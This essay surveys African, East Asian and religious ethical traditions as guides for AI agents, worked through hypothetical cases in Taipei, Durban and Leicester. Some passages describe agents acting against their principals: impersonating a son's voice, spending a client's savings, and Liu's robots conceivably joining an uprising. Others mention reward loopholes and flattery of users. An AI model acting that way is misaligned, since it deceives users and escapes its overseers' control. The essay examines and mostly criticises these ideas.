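At the *kpodziemɔ* ceremony, a family brings a new baby out into the yard, and those present hear a prayer for the child and the community. Ammah and colleagues treat the arrival of AI in a society as a similar occasion and compare the prayer with the five principles of AI4People, a 2018 framework that drew on six earlier sets of AI principles.

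| AI4People principle | Line of the prayer | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | "may our seats be thick; may our brooms be thick" | Everyone should share in the benefits |
| Non-maleficence | "may it respect the world" | The duty extends to people who are not Ga |
| Justice | "may our circle be intact" | Just institutions need social cohesion and the work of both men and women |
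| Explicability | "may its kinsmen be enabled to provide its needs" | Known people answer for decisions |
| Autonomy | "may our circle be intact" | People decide together or turn to their kin, which conflicts with AI4People |

AI4People gives individuals the right to decide for themselves, but according to Ammah and colleagues, relatives in Ga society have a legitimate part in the decision. A triage agent in Accra could accommodate this by asking the patient whom she wants to consult and, if her condition allows, waiting until they have spoken.

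The agreement on the other four principles is weaker evidence than it looks. The prayer is general enough to support almost any decent set of principles, and the connection between accountability and a line about providing for a child is strained. Ammah and colleagues worked from published literature, and no Ga institution adopted their reading. They also call Ubuntu central to the Ga ethos, which makes the study less useful as evidence of a separate West African ethic. The conflict over autonomy is more informative because their comparison found agreement on everything else.

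### What African governments have adopted

Yilma looked for African ethics in the five national AI strategies available in English: those of Mauritius (2018), Egypt (2019), Ghana (2022), Benin (2023) and Rwanda (2023). Only Benin's drew on a distinct African ethic, and it did so indirectly. Under that strategy, those who monitor AI systems should consider people, the planet, peace and solidarity, among other concepts. Yilma regards these as close to Ubuntu, which the strategy never mentions.

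Benin's drafters may simply have combined two international lists. Their list opens with people, the planet, prosperity and peace, which are also headings in the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. Most of the rest, including transparency, privacy and solidarity, matches the groups that Jobin and colleagues found in their count of AI principles.

The other governments relied openly on international models. Mauritius's drafters used OECD members as their benchmark. Ghana planned to circulate the OECD and UNESCO guidelines, and Egypt's 2023 charter for responsible AI sets out the country's interpretation of such texts. Yilma suggests that the choice of drafters partly explains this reliance, since ministries for digital affairs led the work in Benin, Ghana and Rwanda.

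The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights named Ubuntu in a 2021 resolution on AI. In its July 2024 strategy, the African Union asks that future ethics guidelines "respect" values such as Ubuntu. Yilma points out that this wording might only protect these values from AI, without requiring anyone to use them in writing the rules.

Ubuntu has also had some influence on UNESCO. Yilma cites Ruttkamp-Bloem, a member of its drafting group, who wrote that the group added the passage on interconnected societies to bring in Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. Six of the group's 24 experts came from Africa.

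Yilma acknowledges that five countries are a small sample of the continent's 55. The study stops in 2024 and leaves out strategies published only in French, such as Algeria's and Senegal's. It still shows that Ubuntu has had much less influence on African AI policy than its prominence in academic writing suggests.

### Vagueness and the claim to speak for Africa

Yilma thinks governments may have passed over Ubuntu partly because it is too vague to guide them. Scholars list its values as solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, but a developer cannot build a system from such a list. Scholars can also draw different rules from Ubuntu. Van Norren takes it to favour openness towards one's group over individual privacy, whereas Mhlambi, in Wright's summary, condemns digital surveillance because it destroys privacy. They may not disagree, since sharing information with one's family is different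 from sharing it with a bank. But an engineer who has to decide whether a patient's brother may see her HIV test result would need a clear answer.

The criticism is weaker against Metz's theory, which has fairly definite implications for the debt messages and the hospital bed. Fairness was also vague until courts and statisticians specified what it meant. Someone has to do the same for Ubuntu, and Yilma's survey found no African government that had done so.

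Yilma also doubts that Ubuntu can represent the whole continent. The concept is prominent mainly in southern Africa, and the maxim about persons became its standard definition only in the early 1990s. South Africa included Ubuntu in its interim constitution of 1993 but left it out of the current one. Gwagwa and colleagues disagree and argue that outsiders' insistence on Africa's diversity has kept Africans from forming a common position. A common position would be useful in negotiations at UNESCO, where a divided continent has less influence, but a hospital in Accra could not use it to learn how Ga families make decisions.

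### Pressure to conform

If people become persons through their community, the community may also decide that someone is not a person. According to Wright, Mhlambi uses a phrase meaning "not a person" for those who harm the community, for example through algorithms that marginalise people. He adds that they can regain their personhood and that people remain free to choose. But a village could use the same phrase about a gay son or a woman who left her husband.

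An agent could add to this pressure. If the bank in Durban relied on the savings club's recommendation, a food seller who quarrelled with the club's treasurer might lose her access to credit too. She would then hesitate to report that he had taken money.

Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) offer part of an answer in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, where they develop the idea of relational autonomy from moral philosophy and Ubuntu ethics. Gwagwa and colleagues quote a similar account, in which the community helps a person to choose freely how to achieve her own life plan. The bank could apply this by counting the club's recommendation in an applicant's favour but never counting its silence or disapproval against her.

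### Slogans, and an African feminist reply

Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) criticises a pattern in academic writing on Ubuntu. Writers list the problems with AI, introduce Ubuntu as an alternative to individualism, and then offer only general praise for care and harmony. Birhane makes a related complaint about the technology industry, where Ubuntu is now the name of a Linux operating system. A bank could similarly put the maxim on its website and still refuse every applicant above its 10 percent limit.

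Praise for harmony can also hide who gives way to keep the peace. Afrika Techno Policy describes a 2025 reply by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who accept that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can marginalise women. They keep Ubuntu's emphasis on interdependence but rework Ubuntu through African feminist ethics, which addresses power between men and women. Mines and electronic waste sites in the AI supply chain often displace or harm women who farm and care for others in rural areas. Mensah and van Wynsberghe treat this harm as a break in a spiritual order that includes ancestors and future generations, and they call for repair as well as better safeguards.

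Their feminist version would change how an agent handles joint decisions. A triage agent would first ask a woman in private whom she wants to involve, because simply consulting the family might let her husband decide about her operation. The bank would check whether its criteria for a reliable borrower penalise women who stop earning to look after relatives.

Mensah and van Wynsberghe do not go into this much detail, and Afrika Techno Policy faults them for saying little about procedures. Developers who wanted more detailed rules would have to work them out with the women concerned, including those who live near the mines and may never use an agent.

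## Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist proposals

Confucian philosophers, like those who write about Ubuntu, hold that people become persons through their relationships, but Confucians give more weight to the family and to the duties of particular roles. Daoists distrust fixed roles and virtues, and Buddhists doubt that anyone has a lasting self. Many people in East Asia draw on more than one of these traditions, but the three lead to different advice about AI agents. Most of that advice comes from individual scholars, and very little from temples or religious associations.

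In a hypothetical case, a man in Taipei gives an AI agent access to the calendar, phone and pharmacy account of his 81-year-old mother, who lives alone. The agent reorders her blood-pressure tablets, books her check-ups and phones her every Sunday in an imitation of his voice. Over the next six months, he never phones her himself, although she takes every dose of her medication.

### Humaneness, ritual and the duties of a role

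*Ren*, or humaneness, is the highest Confucian virtue. In the *Analects*, his collected sayings, Confucius tells one student that it means loving people. Elsewhere he says that a humane person who wants to succeed helps others to succeed. Pak-Hang Wong (2011) explains in *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* that people realise ren by carrying out the duties of their relationships, so nobody can practise it alone. The five basic relationships are those between parent and child, siblings, husband and wife, ruler and minister, and friends. On this view, someone who gives a child no love or guidance is not really a parent.

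*Li*, or ritual propriety, covers how people carry out those duties, from funerals to the way someone greets a guest or straightens a mat. Wong, in *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, stresses that manner matters as well as action. Confucius complained that people called themselves filial for feeding their parents, which he saw as no different from feeding dogs and horses if they did it without respect.

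The son in Taipei can let an AI agent order his mother's tablets without much loss, because she needs the medicine and not his personal attention to ordering it. The Sunday call is different, since its point was for her to hear from him. Imitating his voice makes matters worse because she believes she has heard from him.

Wong accepts that a robot's gestures can count as care if they fit the way a community already shows care and the recipient sees them as care. Communities differ in how they show care, and someone used to open requests for help may overlook a person who learned as a child never to ask. If the mother thinks asking would burden her son, an agent that waits for a request will do nothing when she mentions, for the second time in a week, that the stairs tire her.

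Existing customs are not always fair, though. Many families expect a daughter-in-law to do the caring, so an agent that followed custom would send the reminders to her. Wong concedes that his approach still needs an account of how li can change and why it should guide people who are not Confucians.

### Seven rules for a robot

In *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, the philosopher JeeLoo Liu (2023) derives seven rules from virtues in the *Analects*. She wrote them for future robots that make moral judgements, but they suit current agents quite well.

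| Virtue | Liu's rule | What it might mean for the agent in Taipei |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Fulfil the assigned role before anything else | Manage medicines and appointments, and leave her savings alone |
| Reciprocity | Avoid what people would least want, if there is another option | Do not send her son a recording of her day |
| Trustworthiness | Speak and act in a trustworthy way | Tell her that she is not talking to her son |
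| Righteousness | Decide what suits the situation | Postpone a routine check-up in the week of her sister's funeral |
| Humility | Be humble in speech and manner | Do not lecture her about salt |
| Respectfulness | Respect the task and the person | Address her in the way she prefers |
| Humaneness | Help people to improve morally, and refuse to help with evil projects | Help her son keep a promise to visit, but not to hide her bank letters |

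Liu means loyalty to the role, not obedience to whoever gives the orders. She notes that Confucius expected a loyal minister to offer the ruler counsel. The agent would have to object if the son told it to stop ordering an expensive medicine, because its job is to look after his mother's health.

Liu puts the role first because she thinks powerful machines should have narrow jobs, and she accepts some harsh results. In the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Liu's robot pulls the lever if it is the trolley's driver, but lets the five die if it is only a passerby. Her self-driving car would not sacrifice its driver to save several pedestrians.

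Narrow roles are a sensible safeguard for agents that hold people's passwords. But a human carer who smelled gas would call for help whether or not her job description covered it, so developers would have to write emergencies into an agent's role. Liu's proposal is riskier where it lets a robot rank radical injustice as worse than physical harm. She finds it conceivable that robots could join an uprising against such injustice, and few companies would want to sell an agent that might. She does leave out filial piety, because a robot with a child's devotion to its designer could be dangerous.

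Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, also starts from roles. He would give robots role obligations instead of rights, according to Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?*

Other proposals borrow mainly the vocabulary of these traditions. *AIT Academy* (2026) organises the training of agents around the Six Arts of classical Confucian education. It treats archery as the ability to identify threats and filter hostile inputs, and charioteering as the ability to keep a system running under attack. In the *Analects*, however, archery is the one contest fit for a gentleman, who bows to his rivals beforehand and drinks with them afterwards. An agent could become excellent at filtering hostile inputs without learning this courtesy towards rivals.

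### Whether the user becomes a better person

Wong would judge a technology partly by how it affects people's ability to fulfil their roles. With online friendship, for example, he would first ask what friends owe each other and then whether the platform helps them meet those obligations. He also looks at the habits a technology encourages, because Confucians think being a person takes continual practice.

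A different agent could keep the son's Sunday afternoons free, tell him that his mother has had a bad week, and leave the phone call to him. She would still get her tablets. He would lose an hour a week, so the original agent might score higher in a customer satisfaction survey, but this one clearly does better on Wong's test.

Confucius adjusted his advice to each student. When Zilu asked whether to act at once on what he had learned, Confucius told him to think of his father and elder brothers first. When Ranyou asked the same question, Confucius told him to go ahead. Confucius explained that Ranyou was timid, while Zilu had the energy of two people. An agent that remembers its users could adjust its advice in a similar way. But an agent trained to please people may well do the opposite, encouraging rash users and sympathizing with timid ones.

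Someone also has to decide what counts as moral improvement. Wong discusses a mobile phone designed to shout back at people who talk too loudly in public, and admits that Confucians need a clearer boundary between acceptable and unacceptable ways of shaping people's emotions. For example, a woman whose father beat her does not need an agent to remind her to ring him. A Confucian could reply that the father failed in his own role, but the agent would need information about the abuse to take that into account. Liu's proposal is safer here because her robot helps with moral improvement only when asked.

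### Harmony in Chinese AI policy

Harmony is the Confucian ideal for all these relationships, and the word is also common in Chinese official documents. In May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, published the Beijing AI Principles with universities, other research institutes and an industry alliance. One of the 15 principles, "Harmony and Cooperation", is to cooperate across disciplines, organisations and countries, partly to avoid a harmful race to develop AI.

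A month later, an expert committee under China's science ministry put "harmony and friendliness" first among its eight principles for governing AI. The committee's 2021 ethical norms list harmony among their aims, along with fairness, justice and safety. None of these documents sets out a Confucian theory of harmony, and much of their content would fit easily into the OECD's principles.

*AI for Social Good, AI for Datong* (Wong, 2021), whose title refers to the Confucian ideal of a "great unity", describes the Chinese government and technology companies as taking an active stance on the role AI should play in people's lives. This vision, called "Tech for Good", is a policy, and Wong's account of roles and ritual neither depends on it nor commits him to it.

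Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led work on a separate set of Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. EngageMedia's *Alternative ethical frameworks for AI* says they include human duties towards AI, such as not doing to AI what people would not want AI to do to them. This duty adapts a rule of Confucius and is closer to his ethics than the committee's principles are.

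### Whether harmony silences dissent

Critics have good reason to distrust the word "harmony". After China's leaders adopted the goal of a "harmonious society" in the 2000s, internet users began to call censorship "harmonising". An agent that aimed at harmony in this sense might delete complaints or steer people away from them.

Confucians reply that harmony is not sameness. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that a gentleman harmonises and does not merely agree, while a petty person agrees but does not harmonise. Wong draws on the philosopher Kam-por Yu, for whom harmony excludes both complete agreement and unprincipled compromise. In his account, people have to balance different things, accept what is acceptable in a view they oppose, and reject what is objectionable in one they support.

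Confucian writers often compare harmony to cooking. In the *Zuozhuan*, an ancient chronicle, the minister Yan Ying tells his duke that a courtier's constant agreement is like seasoning water with more water, which nobody would want to eat. He says a good minister points out what is wrong with a plan the duke likes.

Suppose the mother in Taipei has three children, who use a shared agent to discuss whether she should move into a care home. Two of them want to sell her flat, and the youngest objects. An agent that aimed for agreement might soften the objection, or report that the family is leaning towards a sale. To serve harmony as Wong understands it, the agent would have to pass on the objection in full, ask the other two to answer it, and ask the mother for her view.

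This reply is convincing as an account of the texts, but it gives dissenters little protection. Yan Ying could criticise the duke, but the duke still decided whether to listen. Wong objects to unprincipled compromise because it suppresses people's proper roles, but that objection does not help a daughter who rejects her role. A government can also describe any critic as someone who disagrees in the wrong way. Harmony allows disagreement, but people who rely on it still need rights to object and appeal that do not depend on anyone's view of their role.

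### Wu wei and the use of agents at work

The Daoist term *wu wei* literally means "not acting", but it is usually closer to acting without forcing. *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* (D'Ambrosio, 2025) translates it as "not acting-for", meaning that a wise person does not impose a fixed idea of the good on a situation. According to the *Laozi*, one of the main Daoist classics, a ruler makes people poorer by adding prohibitions and increases the number of robbers by adding laws.

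The *Laozi* also treats talk of humaneness and duty as a sign that people have already lost the way. A Daoist could therefore see Liu's seven rules as part of the problem. D'Ambrosio retells a story from the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter sweets whenever she helped her little brother use the toilet. She worked out that she could get more sweets by making him drink more water. Engineers usually respond to this kind of failure by designing a better reward, but D'Ambrosio questions the wish to turn family life into a reward problem.

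He also discusses a gardener in the *Zhuangzi*, another Daoist classic, who carries water to his plants by hand. The gardener refuses a labour-saving device because he fears it would make his heart mechanical. D'Ambrosio does not read this as a rejection of technology. Perhaps the gardener likes carrying the buckets. If the son in Taipei enjoys cooking for his mother on Saturdays, an agent that "optimises" the task by ordering her meals defeats his reason for doing it.

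*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests a more technical use of wu wei, in which designers reward an agent for achieving its goal through small, reversible actions. The agent in Taipei would then propose a new appointment before cancelling the old one. This is good practice whether or not one accepts Daoism, but the reward gives the agent another target, and it may find loopholes in that as well. D'Ambrosio would prefer a system that stays uncertain about what people want and supports their preferences without trying to maximise them.

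*Flowing intelligences* (Sposato and Dittmar, 2026) combines Daoist ideas with Indigenous knowledge in a "Water Wisdom" framework for organisations. Water is a common Daoist image for wu wei, because it gives way to obstacles and still gets past them. The framework has five principles: yielding as strength, following natural pathways, adaptive persistence, reflective stillness, and transparent clarity.

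For example, a company with 200 employees might want an agent to answer customer complaints. On one reading of these principles, managers would start from how staff already handle complaints and let staff overrule the agent. They would keep adjusting it, pause for a month before giving it more work, and make its decisions easy to inspect. This would probably go better than replacing the whole department at once.

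But water also wears away rock, and a manager could use "adaptive persistence" to describe introducing the agent gradually until staff stop resisting. None of the five principles gives employees a right to refuse, whereas many Indigenous positions on AI begin with that right. Sposato and Dittmar's article is theoretical, so it does not show whether companies that follow the framework treat people any better.

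### A Buddhist test for makers and users

Buddhists use "suffering" to mean both pain and the dissatisfaction that returns soon after people get what they wanted. They trace it to craving and to clinging to the idea of a permanent self. According to the doctrine of non-self, there is no permanent self, and a person is a changing set of processes that depend on other people and things. The doctrine also supports compassion, the wish to free others from suffering, because it implies that the line between my suffering and yours matters less than it seems to.

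The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom argues in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020) that AI guidelines have to combine technical and ethical excellence. He calls this ideal "machine enlightenment", which means realising that all things depend on each other and being committed to relieving all beings of suffering. People can therefore judge a system by whether it moves its makers and users towards the end of suffering. On the podcast The Good Robot, he gives the counterexample of technologists who cut themselves off from others and use their products only to enrich themselves or feed their egos.

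An agent could satisfy most mainstream principles and still fail Hongladarom's test. For example, a hypothetical shopping agent learns a woman's tastes and buys her 40 things in a month, within her budget and with her consent. It keeps her data private and explains every choice. She likes each purchase for a day and then wants the next one. The agent would fail the test because it encourages her craving. The test also applies to the agent's engineers, whose bonuses rise with every order.

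An article in the 2026 volume of the Journal of Buddhist Ethics supports the concern about makers. It uses the idea of preparatory action from Buddhist monastic law to argue that engineers are responsible for building systems that shape what users will later intend. On that argument, the woman's approval of each purchase does not excuse the shopping company.

The end of suffering is a very high standard and hard to measure, and non-Buddhists may see nothing wrong with wanting things. A developer could still use part of it by checking whether people feel more restless after six months of using the agent, and whether they can easily stop.

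Some Buddhist institutions have started to work on AI. Cambodia's CamTech University (2025) has a Center for Buddhist AI Ethics. The Digital Orientalist's *Buddhism and AI* (2026) reports that more than 200 monks and nuns of Bhutan's Central Monastic Body received access to BuddhaBot-Plus, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. Using a chatbot does not amount to taking a position on AI ethics.

Georgetown University's Berkley Center asks whether Buddhists see AI systems as skilful means, which help people towards a goal, or as virtuous friends, who guide them. Skilful means seems the better description. A writer in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle says that AI systems cannot suffer or make ethical choices, and it is hard to see how such a system could be a friend on the path out of suffering.

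### Care as the driver of intelligence

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues propose that care drives intelligence. They define stress as the gap between how things are and how a living system needs or wants them to be, care as the concern to close that gap, and intelligence as the ability to find ways of closing it. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it over a short time. A dog cares about more, and a person can worry about people who will live centuries from now. A system that cares about more has a wider range of problems to solve.

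Doctor and colleagues suggest the bodhisattva vow as a guiding principle for the design of AI. In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva vows to reach awakening for the sake of all beings, so this care has no limit. The argument relies on non-self, because a being without a fixed self can extend its concern indefinitely. Zeng, by contrast, thinks the safest AI would have a sense of self that lets it empathise with people, according to EngageMedia.

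Care can make people cleverer, as parents of sick children often show. But a swindler can be highly intelligent without caring about anyone else, and current language models became capable without any vow. The argument is therefore more persuasive about what intelligence should serve than about where it comes from.

A bodhisattva's concern for all beings also conflicts with Liu's proposal. An agent with that concern might decide that the mother's savings would relieve more suffering elsewhere, whereas Liu's agent would leave them alone because they are outside its role. For agents that can spend other people's money, Liu's limit is the safer choice. A developer could still use the wider concern as a reason for the agent to refuse harmful tasks.

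### Japanese animism and attitudes to robots

Many writers explain Japanese attitudes to robots by animism, the belief that things other than people and animals have spirits. Quartz's *The case for uniting the East and West to build ethical AI* describes the belief in Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, that spirits live in forests, wind and water. People who believe this might find it natural for a machine to have a spirit too. The researcher Danit Gal argues that East Asian users increasingly treat AI as a partner, and the Berkley Center adds that Japan has done so earliest and most consistently.

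The best evidence comes from rituals. Japanese temples and shrines have long held memorial services for worn-out needles and dolls, and since 2015 a temple in Chiba has held funerals for Sony's robot dogs. These funerals are Buddhist, so Shinto can't be the whole explanation. They also have a practical use, because a repair company takes spare parts from the robots.

Studies of attitudes are less favourable to the theory. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries about negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the least negative, and the Japanese were not especially positive. *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2009) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university using tests of automatic associations. Both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, and linked robots more strongly with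 weapons.

Neither study used a representative sample, and both are much older than current AI agents, but a strong effect of animism across the whole population should still have appeared to some degree. Labour shortages, government promotion and popular comics such as *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, could also explain Japan's enthusiasm for robots. They fit the timing better, since Shinto is many centuries older than that enthusiasm. According to EngageMedia's summary of Gal's work, official and corporate policies in Japan, China and South Korea still treat AI mainly as a tool, while the idea of AI as a partner is more common in popular culture, local practices and academic thought.

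Animism may well affect how some owners say goodbye to a robot dog they have lived with for ten years. But it is a poor basis for assuming that an elderly woman in Osaka wants her pharmacy agent to act like a companion, and a developer would learn more by asking her.

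## Catholic, Islamic and Hindu proposals

The pope and Vatican departments can adopt a text on AI in the name of the Catholic Church's roughly 1.4 billion members. Muslims and Hindus have no equivalent body. Sunni scholars reason within several schools of law, and a scholar's ruling carries weight only with people who accept his authority. Hindus follow many texts, teachers and temples. The Islamic and Hindu proposals below therefore come from individual academics.

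The Southern Baptist Convention, a Protestant denomination, passed a resolution on AI in 2023, and The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints gives AI qualified approval in its handbook, according to CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026).

Suppose a Catholic parish, a mosque and a Hindu temple in Leicester run a hardship fund together. They let an AI agent read applications, check bank statements and pay grants of up to £400. In January, a man who can't afford heating applies, and the agent refuses him because his account shows a £3,000 deposit. The money belongs to his sister, who is changing banks.

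### The Rome Call

On 28 February 2020, the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed too, according to Digital Watch's *Call for AI Ethics signed in Vatican*. The Rome Call is a public pledge, not Church teaching. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

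The principle of responsibility matters most for agents. In the Rome Call's current wording, "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does". In Leicester, the fund would have to name a person responsible for the refusal. *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, the Rome Call's account of the signing, has a weaker version, in which those who design and deploy AI must proceed responsibly. Under that version, the software company, the parish, the mosque and the temple could all have been careful, and the man might still find nobody to complain to.

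The Rome Call's signatories also want AI not to have greater profit or the gradual replacement of workers as its "sole goal". The word "sole" would let a company replace half its staff and still claim to comply by saying that it also wanted to serve customers faster. Fortune (2020) expected critics to find the document vague and hard to enforce, and noted that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed.

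### Human and artificial intelligence in *Antiqua et Nova*

Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, set out the theory behind such principles in January 2025. In *Antiqua et nova*, Filipović describes their document as a doctrinal note that draws together several years of Vatican statements. The pope approved the note, so it carries more authority than the Rome Call.

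The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) starts from the Christian belief that intelligence is part of how God made humans in his image. Engineers usually call a system intelligent when it performs tasks that would take intelligence in a person, but *Antiqua et Nova* uses the word more broadly. Following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, it distinguishes reasoning step by step from grasping a truth directly, and it holds that people do both as whole beings, with bodies, relationships and a conscience. For example, someone who has been cold understands another person's need for warmth partly through that experience.

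AI is therefore a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. The note describes AI's abilities as "only a fraction of the broader possibilities of the human mind" (quoted in LaPresse's *Holy See AI is an opportunity but it cannot replace human relationships*, 2025). This argument is about what kind of thing a machine is, not which tasks it can do. AI systems keep taking over tasks that once seemed to need a human mind, but even a system that outperformed people on every test would lack a body and a conscience, so better performance could not refute the note. Someone who thinks intelligence is just performance will reject the definition from the start.

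The practical advice, which depends much less on that definition, is that moral responsibility stays with the people who use AI to make decisions and that nobody should present an AI system as a person. Under this advice, the Leicester agent could write to applicants but could not sign its letters with a human name such as "Margaret".

The Vatican departments also want people to judge each use of AI in its own setting and to respond in line with subsidiarity, the principle of Catholic social teaching that larger bodies should leave decisions to smaller ones that can handle them. The volunteers who know the applicants would decide what the agent may do, and a national charity or a software company would step in only where the volunteers could not cope. Some Indigenous positions also favour local decisions, but on the grounds that a people has a right to govern itself. Subsidiarity is a rule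 about which level of society should act, and it gives the volunteers no veto over a national law.

### What *Magnifica Humanitas* asks for

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. He presented it on 25 May 2026. It is about 40,000 words long, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church, and it ranks above a note from a Vatican department.

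Leo's central demand is that people "disarm" AI. He means this literally for weapons, but he also wants to free AI from the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". He objects to companies or states imposing algorithms without explanation. The three congregations in Leicester have far less power than a ministry, but they could make the same mistake by switching on the agent without asking anyone who depends on the fund.

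According to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), he also asks for strong regulation and for developers to put the common good before profit. In Catholic teaching, the common good is the set of conditions that lets everyone flourish, including a fair share of what a society produces. Leo therefore treats access to the benefits of new technology, such as medical care and knowledge, as a matter of justice. A rule that kept the Leicester agent safe by letting it serve only people whose paperwork is in order would fail this standard of justice.

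### The warning about legal personhood

On 30 October 2026, Leo spoke to AI researchers at a Vatican meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life held with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The Vatican's Italian text of the speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), has five points.

The first point is that people choose the future of AI and must sometimes refuse certain uses of it. Leo values a reliable system above a far more powerful one whose effects nobody can foresee or control. His third point is that people must never delegate certain decisions, and he encouraged states to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. But he then asks for "effective, informed and responsible" human control over decisions about life, liberty and the use of force. This standard is looser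 because it could allow an agent to recommend putting someone on a list of suspects and an official to approve it. Whether the official's control was effective would depend on how many names she had to approve in the time available. The fourth point repeats the encyclical's case for sharing benefits.

Leo XIV's second point is about agents' legal status. He quotes his encyclical, where he wrote that AI systems have no experiences or bodies, feel no joy or pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. He then warns that granting them rights or legal personality, as some propose, could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to deal with a faceless entity.

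A supporter of legal personhood for AI agents could answer that companies are already legal persons, although nobody thinks they feel pain. If the Leicester agent were one too, the man without heating could sue it. But he might win and collect nothing, because the agent owned nothing and everyone who had set it up denied liability. A law could require such an entity to carry insurance and have a human director, which would remove much of the danger Leo describes but also much of the reason for creating the entity. His practical argument is therefore good, and it would hold even if machines had experiences.

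It also allows for disagreement about what machines are. Some Cree and Lakota writers would accept a machine as kin, but kinship would not make it legally liable.

In December 2026, several US bishops endorsed an open letter against moves in Delaware and Argentina to recognise companies run by AI agents (Christian, 2026, *Several US bishops protest legal ‘personhood’ for AI*). They signed as individuals, not on behalf of the US bishops' conference. Other faith leaders and some OpenAI staff also signed. The signatories call legal personhood for AI a "category error" and stress that AI systems are "made, not born". A network sponsored by the Institute for Family Studies, a research organisation, published the letter.

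Leo's last point, which he called perhaps the most urgent, was that people already know many of the right principles and now need institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. People should be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI, and those harmed should get a remedy. For the man in Leicester, this would mean that someone outside the fund could order it to pay.

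### Maslaha and the five protected goods

Muslim jurists start from the Qur'an and reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, but neither covers bank statements or software. For new questions, many jurists turn to *maslaha*, or public welfare. The 11th-century theologian al-Ghazali tied *maslaha* to the *maqasid*, the purposes of Islamic law, and defined it as protecting five goods. The table applies these goods to the Leicester agent.

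| Protected good | How the agent might serve it | How it might damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Keep *zakat*, the alms that Muslims owe each year, for the groups entitled to it | Mix zakat with the fund's other money |
| Life | Pay for heating within an hour | Refuse a sick man over a misread deposit |
| Intellect | Explain a refusal so that the applicant can answer it | Leave volunteers unable to judge a case themselves |
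| Lineage (family) | Help parents keep a home for their children | Tell a woman's in-laws that she has applied |
| Property | Stop fraud against donors | Keep bank statements for some other use |

The list identifies what is at stake but doesn't settle conflicts. Suppose the fund pays out £400,000 a year and loses 6 percent of it to fraud. If the agent also read applicants' private messages, the loss might fall to 2 percent. That would free £16,000, enough for 40 more grants.

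Ezieddin Elmahjub (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, finds two interpretations of maslaha in the Islamic tradition. The first judges an act by how much welfare it produces, so heating 40 homes might justify reading the messages. The second holds that people have duties to God and to each other that no amount of welfare can override. The Qur'an tells believers not to spy on one another, so a jurist who reasoned this way could forbid reading the messages, however many grants resulted. Elmahjub thinks that Islamic jurisprudence supports both kinds of argument, and he concludes that global standards for AI should leave room for several ethical traditions.

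Al-Ghazali allowed an act that the texts would normally forbid only if its benefit was necessary, certain and universal. He forbade passengers to throw one person overboard even if their boat would otherwise sink, because this would save only the others on board and not the whole Muslim community. The extra grants would be neither certain nor universal. The later jurist al-Tufi went much further and let welfare outweigh a text in social and commercial matters, but few jurists followed him.

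*Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence* (Raquib, Channa and colleagues, 2022) uses the maqasid differently. It focuses less on weighing individual actions than on the purposes and character of the people who build and use AI. Under this approach, the mosque would first ask why it wants an agent for the fund. An agent might free overwhelmed volunteers to visit people. But if the volunteers have grown tired of meeting the poor, even a perfectly fair agent would make it easier for them to live with that fault. The question is useful to ask before buying anything, but it gives an engineer little help with the private messages.

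Scholars also disagree about the list. The 20th-century Tunisian scholar Ibn Ashur counted freedom and equality among the law's purposes, and other modern writers have added the environment. A longer list fits AI better, but makes it easier to find a purpose that supports whatever one already wanted. Even an old heading such as lineage can support opposing conclusions. A conservative might use it to argue that a husband should know about his wife's application, and a reformer might use it to protect her and her children from him. An agent would therefore need a ruling from scholars whom the mosque trusts.

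### Common and particular duties in Hindu ethics

*Dharma* means roughly duty or right conduct. Hindu texts distinguish common duties, such as truthfulness and avoiding harm, from *viśeṣa-dharma*, the particular duties that depend on someone's role, stage of life and circumstances. For example, a judge and a mother share the duty to be truthful but may have different particular duties to the same young man.

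Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applies this distinction to language models in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024). Alignment means training a model to follow values its developers have chosen. Varshney argues that through alignment a few companies spread one morality as if it were the only one, much as colonial rulers changed the beliefs of the people they governed. He proposes that developers release models openly so that communities can adapt them to their own particular duties. He also proposes that developers take seriously kinds of knowledge the industry has ignored. As a precedent, he cites Hinduism's long tradition of argument, which has many schools and no final authority.

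For the Leicester fund, one agent could follow shared rules about honesty and privacy, and then apply the mosque's rules to zakat and the temple's rules to its meat-free food parcels. A single company's idea of fair charity would probably fit all three congregations badly.

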